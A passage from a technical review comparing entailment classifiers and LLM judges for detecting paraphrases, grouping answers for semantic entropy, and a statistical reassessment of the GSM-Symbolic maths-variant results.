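Kuhn and colleagues developed the two-way test into a procedure for measuring how uncertain a language model is. The idea is to ask the model the same question several times and see whether the answers differ in meaning, or only in wording. Farquhar and colleagues later used the procedure to detect answers that a model had made up. The grouping works as follows:

1. Put the first answer in a group of its own.
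2. Take the next answer and compare it with the first member of each existing group. Place the question in front of both answers and run the classifier in both directions.
3. If both labels are "entailment", add the answer to that group.
4. If the answer matches no group, start a new one.
5. Repeat until every answer has a group.

The question matters because "Paris" on its own states nothing and so entails nothing, but as an answer to "What is the capital of France?" it entails "The capital of France is Paris."

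The method then adds up the probabilities of the answers in each group. If p(c) is the total for group c, the semantic entropy of the answers is

SE = −Σ p(c) ln p(c)

where the sum runs over all the groups. It is zero if every answer falls into one group, and it rises as the probability spreads over more groups. In an example from Kuhn and colleagues, the answers "Paris", "It's Paris" and "London" have probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. Treated as three different answers, they have an entropy of 0.94. Putting the two Paris answers together lowers it to 0.33.

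An unwanted split raises the entropy. Farquhar and colleagues print three of the BSkyB answers, one with the year and two with the full date. If each counts equally, the two-way rule produces groups with probabilities of 1/3 and 2/3, and the entropy is 0.64. It would be zero if all three answers shared a group. A model that kept giving the same correct information would therefore look uncertain.

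Comparing each new answer with only one member of a group saves time, but it assumes that sameness is transitive. Kuhn and colleagues concede that their classifier's judgments aren't strictly transitive, so the groups may depend on the order of the answers, though they noticed no real problem in practice. Under the looser rule, order could matter even with a perfect classifier. If "in 1998" comes first, both "on 1 October 1998" and "on 3 March 1998" can join its group, although the two dates contradict each other. If one of the full dates comes first, the other starts a separate group.

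The two-way rule did well on short answers. Kuhn and colleagues labelled 300 samples by hand from each of two question-answering datasets, and the rule matched their labels on 92.7% of samples from TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and about 95% from CoQA, which asks questions about a passage. They then raised the temperature, which makes a language model choose improbable words more often. Many answers became nonsensical strings of words from the passage, and accuracy on 100 hand-checked cases fell to 61%. The classifier's accuracy therefore depends heavily on the text it compares. Short factual answers leave little room for extra detail, which may be why the TriviaQA and CoQA scores are higher than the 85% in the dialogue study.

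In *Addressing Uncertainty in LLMs to Enhance Reliability in Generative AI*, Kaur, Samplawski and colleagues (2024) try to stop extra details from splitting a group. They compare "Paris" with a longer answer that adds that the city is romantic and more than 2,000 years old. Both answer the question in the same way, but only the longer one entails the other. They therefore take the higher of the entailment probabilities in the two directions and average it over all members of a group. To test whether the resulting uncertainty scores could screen out a model's wrong answers, they measured the accuracy of the answers that remain as the most uncertain ones are removed. With GPT-4 judging correctness, their method averaged 84.3 on CoQA against 83.9 for the original method, and 84.8 on TriviaQA against 84.6. These gains are small, and they may not come from the higher-of-two rule, since Kaur and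 colleagues also changed how new groups form.

Others still use the strict two-way rule, as *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) does.

### What counts as neutral

*Dive into Deep Learning* defines neutral as "all the other cases", meaning every pair that is neither entailment nor contradiction. *Neuro-symbolic Natural Logic with Introspective Revision for Natural Language Inference* (2022) uses natural logic, a system for reasoning directly with sentences, which recognises seven relations between them. The neutral category includes both reverse entailment, where the hypothesis entails the premise, and independence, where neither sentence settles the truth of the other. Standard training data does little to help a model distinguish these two relations, so the researchers added training examples of reverse entailment.

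A faithful paraphrase with one extra detail can therefore get the same label as an unrelated sentence. Running the classifier in both directions partly solves this, because the paraphrase will entail the original and the unrelated sentence won't. It doesn't help when each text has details the other lacks, as in the pair of news sentences about a magistrate's order.

MNLI's instructions probably make the problem worse for paraphrase detection. A worker asked for a sentence that might be correct would naturally write about the same situation and add something the premise left open. The dialogue study's sentence about the silent cat is what someone might write as a neutral companion to "The cat jumped over the dog", so a classifier that calls the pair neutral has followed its training correctly. Its standard is stricter than that of everyday paraphrase, but the strictness concerns added information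 and has little to do with logical form.

### Longer answers

The difficulty grows with length, because longer texts have more room for details that don't match. Shrivastava and colleagues asked five language models to recommend a course of action in a fictional military crisis between the United States and China. They sampled 20 responses per simulation and wanted a score for how much the responses differed. At first they grouped the responses by two-way entailment and calculated

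inconsistency = Σ (n − |Cᵢ|) / (n² − n)

where n is the number of responses, |Cᵢ| is the size of the group containing response i, and the sum runs over all the responses. The score is 0 if every response falls into one group and 1 if no two share a group.

In preliminary tests, the scores were so high that the researchers couldn't distinguish one model or experiment from another. The looser rule gave the same result, because most pairs were neutral in both directions. The researchers attributed this mainly to the responses. Most were several sentences long, and each was likely to contain a different mix of information, so models rarely gave truly equivalent answers.

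On that account, the classifier was right. The scoring formula also contributed to the problem, since the score would still be 0.95 even if the 20 responses formed ten matching pairs.

The researchers switched to BERTScore, which compares the vectors for the words in two texts and gives a graded result. They computed the vectors with a DeBERTa network fine-tuned on MNLI. In a check on other texts, their inconsistency score averaged 0.08 when a model replaced words with synonyms, 0.17 when it reordered clauses or sentences, and 0.37 when it changed the meaning but kept the structure. A network trained on entailment can therefore contain useful information about similarity that isn't reflected in its three labels.

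A high similarity score can also be misleading. In *Assessing LLM Reliability on Temporally Recent Open-Domain Questions*, Krishnappa, Das and colleagues (2026) had four language models answer 11,515 questions from Reddit and compared each answer with a summary of what Reddit users had said. A classifier trained on MNLI labelled only 3.4% to 9.0% of the pairs as entailment, depending on the model, and about 86% to 90% as neutral. The researchers also turned each text into an embedding, a single vector, and measured the cosine similarity of each pair, which is 100% when the two vectors point the same way. The average was above 99% for every model, which Krishnappa and colleagues took as a sign that the models preserved meaning through extensive paraphrasing.

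In one of the paper's own examples, a model asked for the strangest unsolved mystery named the disappearance of Amelia Earhart. The summary of users' replies mentioned the pyramids, the Dyatlov Pass, the Bermuda Triangle and a missing TV remote, but not Earhart. The two texts had a similarity score of 99.52%, yet they are clearly not paraphrases, and "neutral" is a reasonable label. Many of the other pairs may not have been paraphrases either, so the low entailment rate is weak evidence about whether classifiers miss real paraphrases.

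Still, some researchers prefer embeddings for grouping answers. *Improving Uncertainty Quantification in Large Language Models via Semantic Embeddings* (2024) gives two accurate descriptions of heating ice that failed the two-way test because they presented the information in a different order. It proposes using the average cosine similarity between embeddings instead. *Embedding Semantic Entropy* (2026) keeps the groups but forms them by distance between embeddings. Neither approach uses a neutral label that could be misread, but the Earhart example shows that embeddings can be close because the answers share a topic.

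### Rewordings and unfamiliar pairs

A classifier may also change its label when only the wording changes. Srikanth, Carpuat and Rudinger, in *How Often Are Errors in Natural Language Reasoning Due to Paraphrastic Variability?*, measured this kind of instability with 7,782 human-written rewordings of 1,000 reasoning problems. Their measure is the probability that a model gets two wordings of the same problem both right or both wrong. If θ is the share of a problem's wordings that the model gets right, then

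consistency = 1 − 2E[θ(1 − θ)]

where E is the average over problems. A model with 80% accuracy could have a consistency of 1, if it got every wording of some problems right and every wording of the others wrong. Its consistency could also be as low as 0.68, if it got 80% of the wordings of each problem right.

No tested model combined high accuracy with high consistency. Pretraining greatly improved consistency, but fine-tuning did not. The evidence is indirect, because the models judged which explanation was more plausible, or whether new information made a conclusion more or less likely, rather than assigning the three entailment labels. But if entailment classifiers are similarly inconsistent, the two-way rule will be affected most, because it needs two correct verdicts on every paraphrase. A classifier that recognised 90% of true entailments would accept only 81% of pairs that entail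 each other, if its errors in the two directions were independent.

Instability might matter more on unfamiliar text. *LLM and Human Modes of Representation* cites evidence that BERT had trouble with inferences that differed substantially from its training examples. The dialogue study's telephone talk was familiar in itself, because MNLI includes Switchboard sentences. It also didn't seem especially hard, since an early neural network tested by Williams and colleagues scored 72.2% on the telephone pairs, the same as its average over all ten kinds of text.

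The way the sentences were paired may have been less familiar to the classifier. GPT-4o's paraphrases kept the speaker's opening words and reworded the rest. MNLI's workers wrote new sentences, few of which were close edits of the premise. In 1.2% of cases the hypothesis differed from the premise by adding, replacing or moving a single word, and in 0.9% it differed only by deletion.

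## Whether language models do judge paraphrases better

The 13-point gap in the dialogue study comes from one set of sentences, labelled by the researchers who needed the filter. LLM judges mostly don't beat entailment classifiers on other texts, as they should if the performance premise is true in general. In four other comparisons, the best classifier came close to the best LLM judge or beat it. Each comparison differed from the dialogue study in its items, human standard and question, so none of them repeats it.

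### Marking and grouping answers

Balamurali and Cheng (2025), in *Revisiting NLI*, tested whether a classifier could replace GPT-4o for marking answers to questions. They collected 3,000 answers from several chatbots, and human annotators marked whether each one matched a reference answer. The classifier was a DeBERTa network trained on about 885,000 entailment pairs from MNLI and other collections. It took the chatbot's answer as premise and the reference as hypothesis, with the question in front of both. Testing entailment in only this direction suits the task, because a long answer that contains the right one should pass.

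The classifier agreed with the annotators on 83.57% of answers and GPT-4o on 83.60%. When Balamurali and Cheng added a check for whether the reference appeared word for word in the answer, the classifier's figure rose to 84.5%. (Their abstract gives 89.9%, which doesn't match their results.)

Each system's errors can also be estimated from the published scores. The annotators accepted about 2,186 of the 3,000 answers. The classifier rejected about 415 of those and accepted 78 of the 814 wrong answers, while GPT-4o rejected about 387 and accepted 105. Both were too strict, GPT-4o only slightly less so. Accepting every answer would have scored 73%, well above the 56% scored by Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model that Balamurali and Cheng also tried as a judge.

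Grouping answers by meaning gave a similarly close result. An appendix to *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* uses 131 questions with several correct answers, such as "Name a continent on Earth". GPT-4o-mini answered each question 100 times, and one person sorted the answers by meaning. The researchers then applied the two-way rule to labels from GPT-4o-mini and, separately, to labels from a DeBERTa classifier. GPT-4o-mini saw the question and both answers and had to say whether the first "semantically" entailed the second, while the classifier saw only the answers.

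For questions whose answers fell into more than one group, GPT-4o-mini's grouping agreed with the human one on 84% of answer pairs and the classifier's on 85%. For questions whose answers all meant the same, agreement was 80% and 89%, so GPT-4o-mini wrongly separated 20% of pairs and the classifier 11%. GPT-4o-mini scored higher on a different measure, how much one grouping reveals about the other (0.72 against 0.64 for the first set of questions). The researchers called the two methods roughly similar and used the classifier because it was cheaper.

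### Faulty rewordings and solution steps

Gogoulou, Zahra and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Detect Intrinsic Hallucinations in Paraphrasing and Machine Translation?*, gave models a sentence with two rewordings, one of them faulty. A rewording counted as faulty if the original didn't entail it. Leaving something out was allowed, so "it is cold" would be an acceptable rewording of "it is cold and wet", but "it is cold and windy" would be faulty. Annotators introduced most of the faults deliberately, for example by changing a name, number, date or tense, or by adding something. The test set had 119 items in English and 119 in Swedish.

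The classifier, a multilingual network related to RoBERTa, scored each rewording for entailment, and the one with the lower score was treated as faulty. Ten language models chose between the rewordings under six prompts. With some prompts, the models had to pick the "hallucination", with or without a definition. With others, they had to pick the rewording that contradicted the original, the one that supported it, or the one that was "a bad paraphrase".

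The researchers report F1, a score from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed cases and false alarms. In English the classifier reached 0.90. Only three of the 60 combinations of language model and prompt did better, all with the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, whose scores ran from 0.69 to 0.94. In Swedish the classifier reached 0.92 and no combination beat it, even with prompts in Swedish. The best combination scored 0.88, using the model Mixtral.

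The pattern mostly reversed when the rewordings were translations. Either Llama 3 or Mixtral beat the classifier in three of four directions between English, French and German, but not from French to English. Gogoulou and colleagues suggest that language models may have learned from translations in their training data.

Some models' scores depended heavily on the prompt. The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 scored 0.35 in English when asked to identify the "hallucination" without a definition, and 0.87 when asked which rewording supported the original. A language model's score on a single prompt can therefore mostly reflect the choice of prompt.

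Tan, Choy and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Creativity Evaluation of Language Models Across Open-Ended Tasks*, needed a tool to group steps in solutions to practical problems, such as using household objects in unusual ways. To choose one, they asked three people whether each of 55 pairs of steps showed entailment, and took the majority answer for each pair. A DeBERTa classifier matched the majority answer on 78.1% of pairs and GPT-4o on 72.7%, a difference of three pairs. Four other classifiers matched it on between 47.2% and 67.3% of pairs.

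Tan and colleagues reasonably chose the DeBERTa model for their own work, but the result is weak evidence about classifiers in general. With five classifiers compared on only 55 pairs, the best score was probably partly due to luck. The lowest score came from RoBERTa-large fine-tuned on MNLI, the kind of classifier used in the dialogue study. It scored about 25 points below GPT-4o, and also below the 52.7% that a program would have scored by always answering "no".

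The table shows these results and those of the dialogue study. Figures are percentages of agreement with people, except in the two rows of F1 scores.

| Study | Items and human standard | Question for the LLM judge | Rule for the classifier | LLM judge | Classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utting and colleagues | 400 dialogue sentences; is it a paraphrase? | Are the two sentences paraphrases? | Label is "entailment"; direction not stated | GPT-4o: 98 | 85 |
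| Balamurali and Cheng | 3,000 answers; does it match the reference? | Grade the answer against the reference | Answer entails reference | GPT-4o: 83.6 | 83.6; 84.5 with word match |
| *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* | Answers to 131 questions; same meaning? | Does one answer entail the other? Asked both ways | Two-way entailment | GPT-4o-mini: 84 (several meanings), 80 (one meaning) | 85, 89 |
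| Gogoulou and colleagues, English | 119 pairs of rewordings; which is not entailed? | Six wordings | Lower entailment score is faulty | Best F1: 0.94 | F1: 0.90 |
| Gogoulou and colleagues, Swedish | 119 pairs of rewordings; which is not entailed? | Six wordings, in two languages | Lower entailment score is faulty | Best F1: 0.88 | F1: 0.92 |
| Tan and colleagues | 55 pairs of solution steps; is there entailment? | Is there entailment? | Label is "entailment" | GPT-4o: 72.7 | 78.1 (best of five) |

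A more recent comparison, *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (October 2026), suggests that paraphrase can still be a weak point for classifiers. It describes a system that combines many verdicts from a DeBERTa entailment classifier. On 390 answers based on supplied documents or data, the system detected errors about as well as a language model, with a quarter fewer false alarms. But it scored only 0.621 on LLM-AggreFact, a benchmark in which claims often paraphrase their source. The researchers attribute the low score to the classifier treating paraphrases as unsupported.

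MiniCheck, a version of FLAN-T5-large trained to check claims against documents, has the better score on that benchmark, 0.750. It is a small specialised model, so its lead is not evidence in favour of LLM judges. The lead does suggest that a classifier's trouble with paraphrase depends on how it was trained.

### PARAPHRASUS

Michail, Clematide and Opitz (2024) found that Llama and other language models did little better than chance on a multilingual version of PAWS, the collection of pairs with high word overlap. Much smaller models trained on PAWS did far better. But on pairs that people had rated for similarity, the trained models accepted many with clearly different meanings, while the language models' judgments looked more sensible. Because the ranking depended on the dataset, the researchers built the PARAPHRASUS benchmark from ten datasets, with 43,976 pairs in total.

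Three of the ten datasets mix paraphrases with non-paraphrases: the multilingual PAWS, the news corpus with the magistrate pair, and 338 very similar pairs that two of the researchers' annotators relabelled. Five contain only supposed non-paraphrases. Of these, three consist of neutral and contradictory pairs from entailment datasets, in both orders, and two consist of pairs that people had rated as moderately similar at most.

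The last two datasets contain only paraphrases. One has 167 pairs from the guidelines for Abstract Meaning Representation, a notation meant to assign the same structure to sentences with the same meaning. The other has 600 pairs of sentences written for readers at different levels. Because the labels are fixed in advance, the benchmark can measure wrong acceptances and wrong rejections separately.

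Michail and colleagues tested the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, compressed to save memory, with three versions of a question, which asked whether two sentences were "paraphrases", "semantically equivalent" or "expressing the same content". They compared it with XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual version of RoBERTa, fine-tuned on the English PAWS pairs. Because this training made XLM-RoBERTa a paraphrase classifier, PARAPHRASUS doesn't directly test whether language models judge paraphrases better than entailment classifiers. All figures in the table are error percentages.

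| Test | Trained classifier | Llama 3, "paraphrases" | Llama 3, "semantically equivalent" | Llama 3, "expressing the same content" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multilingual PAWS | 15.2 | 44.7 | 40.7 | 38.1 |
| News corpus | 33.4 | 23.6 | 45.9 | 37.5 |
| 338 very similar pairs | 54.1 | 56.2 | 37.6 | 41.7 |
| Non-paraphrases only (average of five) | 30.0 | 9.3 | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| Paraphrases from meaning guidelines | 31.4 | 9.0 | 34.7 | 35.3 |
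| Paraphrases at different reading levels | 5.3 | 14.7 | 47.3 | 37.5 |
| Overall | 27.5 | 20.9 | 27.9 | 25.7 |

The overall figure gives equal weight to the mixed datasets, the non-paraphrases and the paraphrases. Llama 3 won on this figure when asked about "paraphrases" and narrowly lost when asked about being "semantically equivalent". The second wording made it much stricter. It wrongly accepted 1.2% of the non-paraphrases, down from 9.3%, but wrongly rejected an average of 41.0% across the two sets of paraphrases, up from 11.8%. Adding four worked examples from PAWS to the prompt also made Llama 3 stricter, and its best overall error with such examples was 24.2%.

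On the 338 very similar pairs, every system made more errors than a program that always answered "no", which would be wrong only on the paraphrases, about 32% of the pairs. People also found these pairs hard. The two annotators, a semantics expert and a student, disagreed on 56 of them. Discussion left 13 of those unresolved, and these were labelled non-paraphrases.

The non-paraphrase labels are also less certain than they look, because a neutral pair may differ only by an added detail. In the crowdworker study by Gold and colleagues, about half of the pairs with entailment in only one direction were paraphrases. In PARAPHRASUS, a model would be marked wrong for accepting the dialogue study's silent cat example as a paraphrase.

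Some of Llama 3's errors are hard to excuse, however. Michail and colleagues list pairs that it got wrong under all three wordings. It accepted a near-contradiction, in which one sentence denies that the coming threat was from sleeper cells and the other calls such cells the only serious threat. It also accepted an instruction to turn every d or t into a c as a paraphrase of a statement about how many c's the result should contain. And it rejected these three true paraphrases:

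| First sentence | Second sentence |
|---|---|
| The girl was saddened by the disaster. | The disaster saddened the girl. |
| The boy looked up the answer. | The boy looked the answer up. |
| Behavioral problems. | Problems behaving. |

The girl's sentences differ only in active and passive voice, and the boy's only in the position of "up". Such unanimous errors were uncommon, though. In 92% of cases where at least one wording led to an error, another led to the right answer.

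Michail and colleagues also tried to improve the trained classifier by replacing the human labels on its PAWS training pairs with Llama 3's verdicts. The classifier's overall error rose from 27.5% to between 34.3% and 46.4%, depending on which verdicts they used. They took this as a sign that the human labels were mostly good. But they thought Llama 3's verdict was reasonable in one case, where it accepted two sentences about 568 Polish guns as paraphrases and the PAWS label did not.

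### Yes-or-no scores

An LLM judge doesn't have to write out a verdict. ParaPLUIE, described by Lemesle, Chevelu and colleagues (2025), in *Paraphrase Generation Evaluation Powered by an LLM*, instead compares the probabilities that a model gives to the words "yes" and "no" after the question "Do these two sentences mean the same thing?" For a source sentence S and a candidate rewording H, the score is

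ParaPLUIE(S, H) = ln( p(yes | S, H) / p(no | S, H) )

A score above zero means that "yes" is more probable than "no", so zero is a natural threshold. If the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.8 and "no" 0.2, the score is ln 4, or about 1.39.

Lemesle and colleagues used Mistral 7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters. They compared ParaPLUIE with measures based on word overlap or on vectors, including BERTScore, but not with an entailment classifier. The third column of the table gives the accuracy of always choosing the more common label. BERTScore has an advantage because its threshold was chosen after the fact to be the best for each dataset, while ParaPLUIE's threshold is always zero.

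| Dataset | Pairs | Commoner label | ParaPLUIE, plain question | ParaPLUIE, with examples | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News corpus | 5,801 | 67% | 78% | 75% | 73% |
| PAWS | 8,000 | 56% | 56% | 75% | 64% |
| Rewordings by a search algorithm | 146 | 69% | 90% | 90% | 84% |
| Rewordings by language models | 578 | 79% | 82% | 79% | 80% |
| Handmade pairs | 200 | 50% | 90% | 86% | 57% |

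The handmade pairs show the benefit of a language model most clearly. Two experts designed pairs such as "He can't take the joke" and "He can't take the joker" to be easy for people and hard for the older measures. BERTScore's scores correlate closely with how many characters differ between the sentences, while ParaPLUIE's hardly do.

On PAWS, asking Mistral the plain question did no better than always answering "no". Mistral accepted 97% of the true paraphrases, but about half of the pairs it accepted were not paraphrases. Adding six examples to the prompt raised accuracy to 75%. Some of that gain may have been specific to the test, because the examples used source sentences from PAWS and the news corpus.

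The paraphrases written by language models most resemble the sentences in the dialogue study, which GPT-4o both wrote and judged. On these paraphrases, ParaPLUIE did barely better than accepting every pair. Lemesle and colleagues suspect that language models have the same flaws when judging paraphrases as when writing them. Most of these pairs had only one human label, so some apparent errors may be the annotator's.

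The method's successor did less well in French. In *-PLUIE*, Lemesle, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) tested larger models, Phi-4 and the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3, on sentences in which people had swapped words for synonyms or for similar-looking words with other meanings. The method's accuracy ranged from 70% to 75% with zero as the threshold. Ordinary yes-or-no answers were 74% accurate for Phi-4 and 71% for Llama 3. Only 33.6% of the pairs were paraphrases, so always answering "no" would have been about 66% accurate. Phi-4's yes-or-no answers missed half of the true paraphrases.

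The older measures scored 33% on the same sentences, but that exaggerates their weakness because the researchers set each cutoff to maximise F1, which led these measures to accept every pair.

### Changed relations and missing names

An error rate is more informative when the kind of error is known. *Semantic-KG* (Wei, Morrell and colleagues, 2025) controlled the differences between texts by generating them from knowledge graphs, which store facts as triples such as (Henry VIII, child, Elizabeth I). The researchers altered the facts by removing or replacing either an entity, such as a person or a drug, or a relation between two entities. A language model then turned the original and altered facts into prose. The benchmark includes a text only if a language model could recover exactly the right triples from it.

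Two texts based on the same facts counted as having the same meaning, and a text based on altered facts counted as different. The texts covered general knowledge, finance, biology and medicine, with average lengths from about 87 to 206 words. A person who checked 100 of them found that 99 expressed their facts correctly, though annotators agreed that only 75 sounded natural.

LLM judges matched or beat the older measures on changed relations, and GPT-4o did especially well when one relation replaced another. The older measures beat most of the LLM judges on missing or replaced entities. BERTScore also beat every LLM judge on the biology texts. Wei and colleagues conclude that LLM judges suit tasks where the relation matters, such as distinguishing a drug that treats a disease from one that causes similar symptoms.

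The comparison was somewhat unfair to the LLM judges. Wei and colleagues tuned the older measures' cutoffs on part of the benchmark but did not calibrate the judges. They also asked the judges whether two texts were "semantically similar". A 150-word text with one name missing is surely similar to the original, but the benchmark counts a "yes" in that case as an error. They did not test an entailment classifier, though a perfect one using the two-way rule would reject a text with a missing fact.

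### Newer models

GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Mistral 7B date from 2023 and 2024, so their scores are now mostly outdated as a measure of what LLM judges can do. Those scores still matter for explaining the dialogue study, which used GPT-4o. Results from newer models are less complete, but they give no reason to expect 98% agreement everywhere.

*Peerify* (2026), a benchmark for checking claims in peer reviews, used GPT-5-mini to decide whether two claims expressed the same proposition. A person who judged 150 pairs without seeing the model's verdicts reached the same verdict on 89.3% of them (95% interval about 83% to 93%). Agreement was lowest, at 84%, for claims extracted by a model that tended to write long claims or leave out context. The researchers describe these as the pairs where equivalence is a matter of judgement. The paper did not test an entailment classifier on this task.

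Newer language models can also fall short of people at assigning entailment labels. *Lost in Translation, Found in Other Benchmarks* (2026) reports average F1 scores of 0.79 and 0.73 for two of them on 315 Hebrew pairs, against 0.82 and 0.89 for two human annotators. Contradiction was the hardest label for both models and both people. These results only cover entailment in Hebrew, so they don't show how well the models recognise paraphrases.

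### Where the advantage appears

Only two of the direct comparisons scored both kinds of system against human judgements of whether texts meant the same thing. GPT-4o beat the classifier by 13 points on the dialogue sentences, but GPT-4o-mini and a classifier were about level at grouping short answers. In the other comparisons, annotators judged something closer to entailment: whether an answer gave the reference answer, whether a rewording followed from the original, or whether one step entailed another. Classifiers did well on these tasks, as would be expected of good ones.

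The advantage also depends on the classifier. GPT-4o beat the RoBERTa model by 25 points on solution steps, a larger gap than in the dialogue study, but another classifier beat GPT-4o on the same pairs. The classifier that tied with GPT-4o on the 3,000 answers was trained on several entailment datasets, while both classifiers in the dialogue study were trained on MNLI. LLM judges vary just as widely, and small ones could do worse than a program that gave every pair the same answer.

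There is therefore good evidence that GPT-4o judges paraphrases of short dialogue sentences better than MNLI classifiers do, under a generous standard of paraphrase. LLM judges also did better on most of the translation tests, and they usually beat measures of word overlap when a small change in wording altered the meaning. But a good entailment classifier was often just as accurate on short factual answers and on rewordings with a planted error.

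## What failures on altered maths problems show

Utting and colleagues cite a single source for the strength premise, a test of grade-school maths. Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, gave 25 language models maths problems with changed names, numbers or clauses. Accuracy usually fell, and they suggested that the models copy solution steps from their training data instead of reasoning logically. But GPT-4o, the LLM judge in the dialogue study, did as well on the basic variants as on the originals, and no model had to say whether two statements were equivalent.

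### How the test works

The original problems came from GSM8K, a collection of more than 8,000 word problems that need only basic arithmetic. Because GSM8K is widely used, some of its questions may have ended up in training data, so a high score could partly reflect memory. Mirzadeh and colleagues took 100 of its test questions and replaced the names and numbers with variables. They added conditions to keep the answers sensible, such as requiring a division to give a whole number. They generated 50 variants of each question, or 5,000 in all. Every prompt began with eight other problems and their step-by-step solutions.

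One template is about a collection of toys. It gives the numbers of building blocks (x), stuffed animals (y) and stacking rings (z), and the total (t) once some bouncy balls have joined them. The number of balls is

b = t − (x + y + z)

The original values in the table come from *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, a 2025 critique by Desi Ivanova, Ilija Ilievski and Momchil Konstantinov in ICLR Blogposts. Variants A and B are invented but stay within the template's ranges.

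| | Blocks | Stuffed animals | Rings | Total | Bouncy balls (answer) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 31 | 8 | 9 | 62 | 14 |
| Variant A | 40 | 20 | 15 | 175 | 100 |
| Variant B | 60 | 30 | 25 | 235 | 120 |

Other versions of the test changed the number of clauses, and adding clauses made the problems harder as well as different. One problem asks for the cost of a 60-minute phone call at $0.60 a minute, falling to $0.50 after 10 minutes. The answer is $31, or $36 without the price cut. A further cut to $0.30 after 25 minutes brings the cost to $24, and a 25% discount on bills over $10 then brings it to $18.

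The last version added a clause that looked relevant but didn't affect the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average." The smaller kiwis still count, so the total is still 190.

### GPT-4o's scores

The table gives the percentage of correct answers for five of the 25 models. OpenAI trained o1-preview to reason at length before answering. Google's Gemma and Microsoft's Phi are families of small models.

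| Model | 100 originals | New names and numbers | One added clause | Two added clauses | Irrelevant clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 93.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 95.0 | 91.7 | 81.1 | 72.4 | 54.1 |
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 95.4 | 94.0 | 77.4 |
| Gemma2-9b-it | 87.0 | 79.1 | 68.1 | 41.8 | 22.3 |
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0 | 80.7 | 63.4 | 37.5 | 18.0 |

GPT-4o's score fell by 0.1 points when the names and numbers in the problems changed, a drop Mirzadeh and colleagues call negligible. Small models' scores fell more. In separate tests, changing only the names affected scores less than changing only the numbers did.

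Added clauses lowered nearly every model's accuracy. Arithmetic errors explain some of the drop, because longer solutions need more calculations, but they can't explain all of it in a model like Gemma2-9b-it. Mirzadeh and colleagues checked the calculations in its answers to problems with two added clauses and found 97.1% of them correct. At that rate, if each problem needed eight calculations, about 79% of its answers would still be right. Only 41.8% were, so it must often have chosen the wrong operations. GPT-4o lost seven points on the same problems, so longer chains of reasoning gave it some trouble too.

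### Disputed statistics

Even the drop on the basic variants is uncertain for most models. Each original score comes from only 100 questions, so GPT-4o's score of 95% has a 95% confidence interval of about 89% to 98%. Mirzadeh and colleagues treated the original score as exact when they compared it with the 50 variant scores. By that test, most models' scores differed significantly, but those of GPT-4o and Llama 3 8B did not. Ivanova and colleagues allowed for chance in both scores and found no significant difference for 21 of the 25 models. Of the other four, three did worse on the variants and one did better.

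Two of those four exceptions may come from errors in the published table. The base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3 8B have identical scores on the variants, although their scores on the originals differ by 13 points. The two versions of Gemma 7B show the same pattern. Someone may have copied a score from one row to another.

Ivanova and colleagues also tested seven reasonably independent models as a group and found weak evidence of a general decline. The decline was significant at the 5% level when they used the largest model in each family, but not in a two-sided test on the smallest.

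The variants have larger numbers, so a decline need not come from poor reasoning. The toy template requires a total of at least 100, so it can't produce the original problem, whose total is 62. Ivanova and colleagues estimated that if Phi-3.5-mini always chose the correct operations, it would get all three sums in this problem right 82.1% of the time with the template's ranges and 86.6% of the time with ranges closer to the original. This 4.5-point gap is most of the 5.9 points that Phi-3.5-mini lost on the full test, although one template may not represent the other 99. The estimated gap for Llama 3 8B was under a point.

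In a revised appendix, Mirzadeh and colleagues concede that their results are not significant under their critics' assumptions. They reject one of those assumptions, that answering a question is like tossing a weighted coin. Let o be an original problem and v a version with only the names changed. For a true reasoner, they argue,

P(v correct | o correct) = 1 and P(v correct | o wrong) = 0

because a new name should make no difference. Gemma2-9b didn't meet this standard, and failed some renamed versions of problems it had solved.

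This requires consistency, which a model could lack even if its average stayed the same. GPT-4o probably lacks it too. Its score on the 50 sets of variants had a standard deviation of 1.87 points. A perfectly consistent solver would have a standard deviation of zero, while the number of heads in a hundred tosses of a coin weighted at 94.9% would have one of 2.2. But inconsistency can have many causes. Mirzadeh and colleagues accept that people also make slips, but think these are very rare on problems this easy.

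The most careful reanalysis treats each template as having its own difficulty. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, reran the basic test on 20 of the open models and fitted a mixed model to each one's answers. If P is the probability of a correct answer to a question from template i, then

ln(P / (1 − P)) = a + bV + uᵢ

where V is 0 for an original and 1 for a variant, and uᵢ is an adjustment for how easy or hard template i is. If b is clearly below zero, the variants are harder for that language model than their originals. The adjustment matters because 50 variants of one problem are not 50 independent pieces of evidence.

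Only eight of the 20 models showed a significant effect, before any correction for having run 20 tests. To see whether large numbers were responsible, Długosz and colleagues added a measure of them to the formula:

g = Σ log₁₀ n

The sum covers the whole numbers written as digits in the question. For the toy problem, g is about 5.1 in the original and 6.3 in variant A. With g included, the difference between originals and variants was no longer significant for four of the eight.

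Długosz and colleagues also reworded the worked examples in the prompt. For five of the eight models, the effect disappeared under all four new formats. Phi-2 kept its deficit when it wrote solutions in English but lost it when it wrote a short program for a computer to run, which suggests it had trouble with arithmetic. Gemma-2b improved with a format that listed the known quantities first, so it may have been losing track of which number belonged to which object. There were only two models for which they found no better explanation than patterns learnt in training.

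Their results don't rule out a drop in the other 12 models, since a test based on 100 original problems can easily miss a drop of a few points. They also left out the problems with irrelevant clauses, all models above 30 billion parameters and all of OpenAI's models. The work therefore weakens the general claim about language models but doesn't test GPT-4o, which had no drop on the basic variants to explain.

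### Solving variants and judging equivalence

Suppose that the drop were large and real for every model. It would still say little about logical equivalence.

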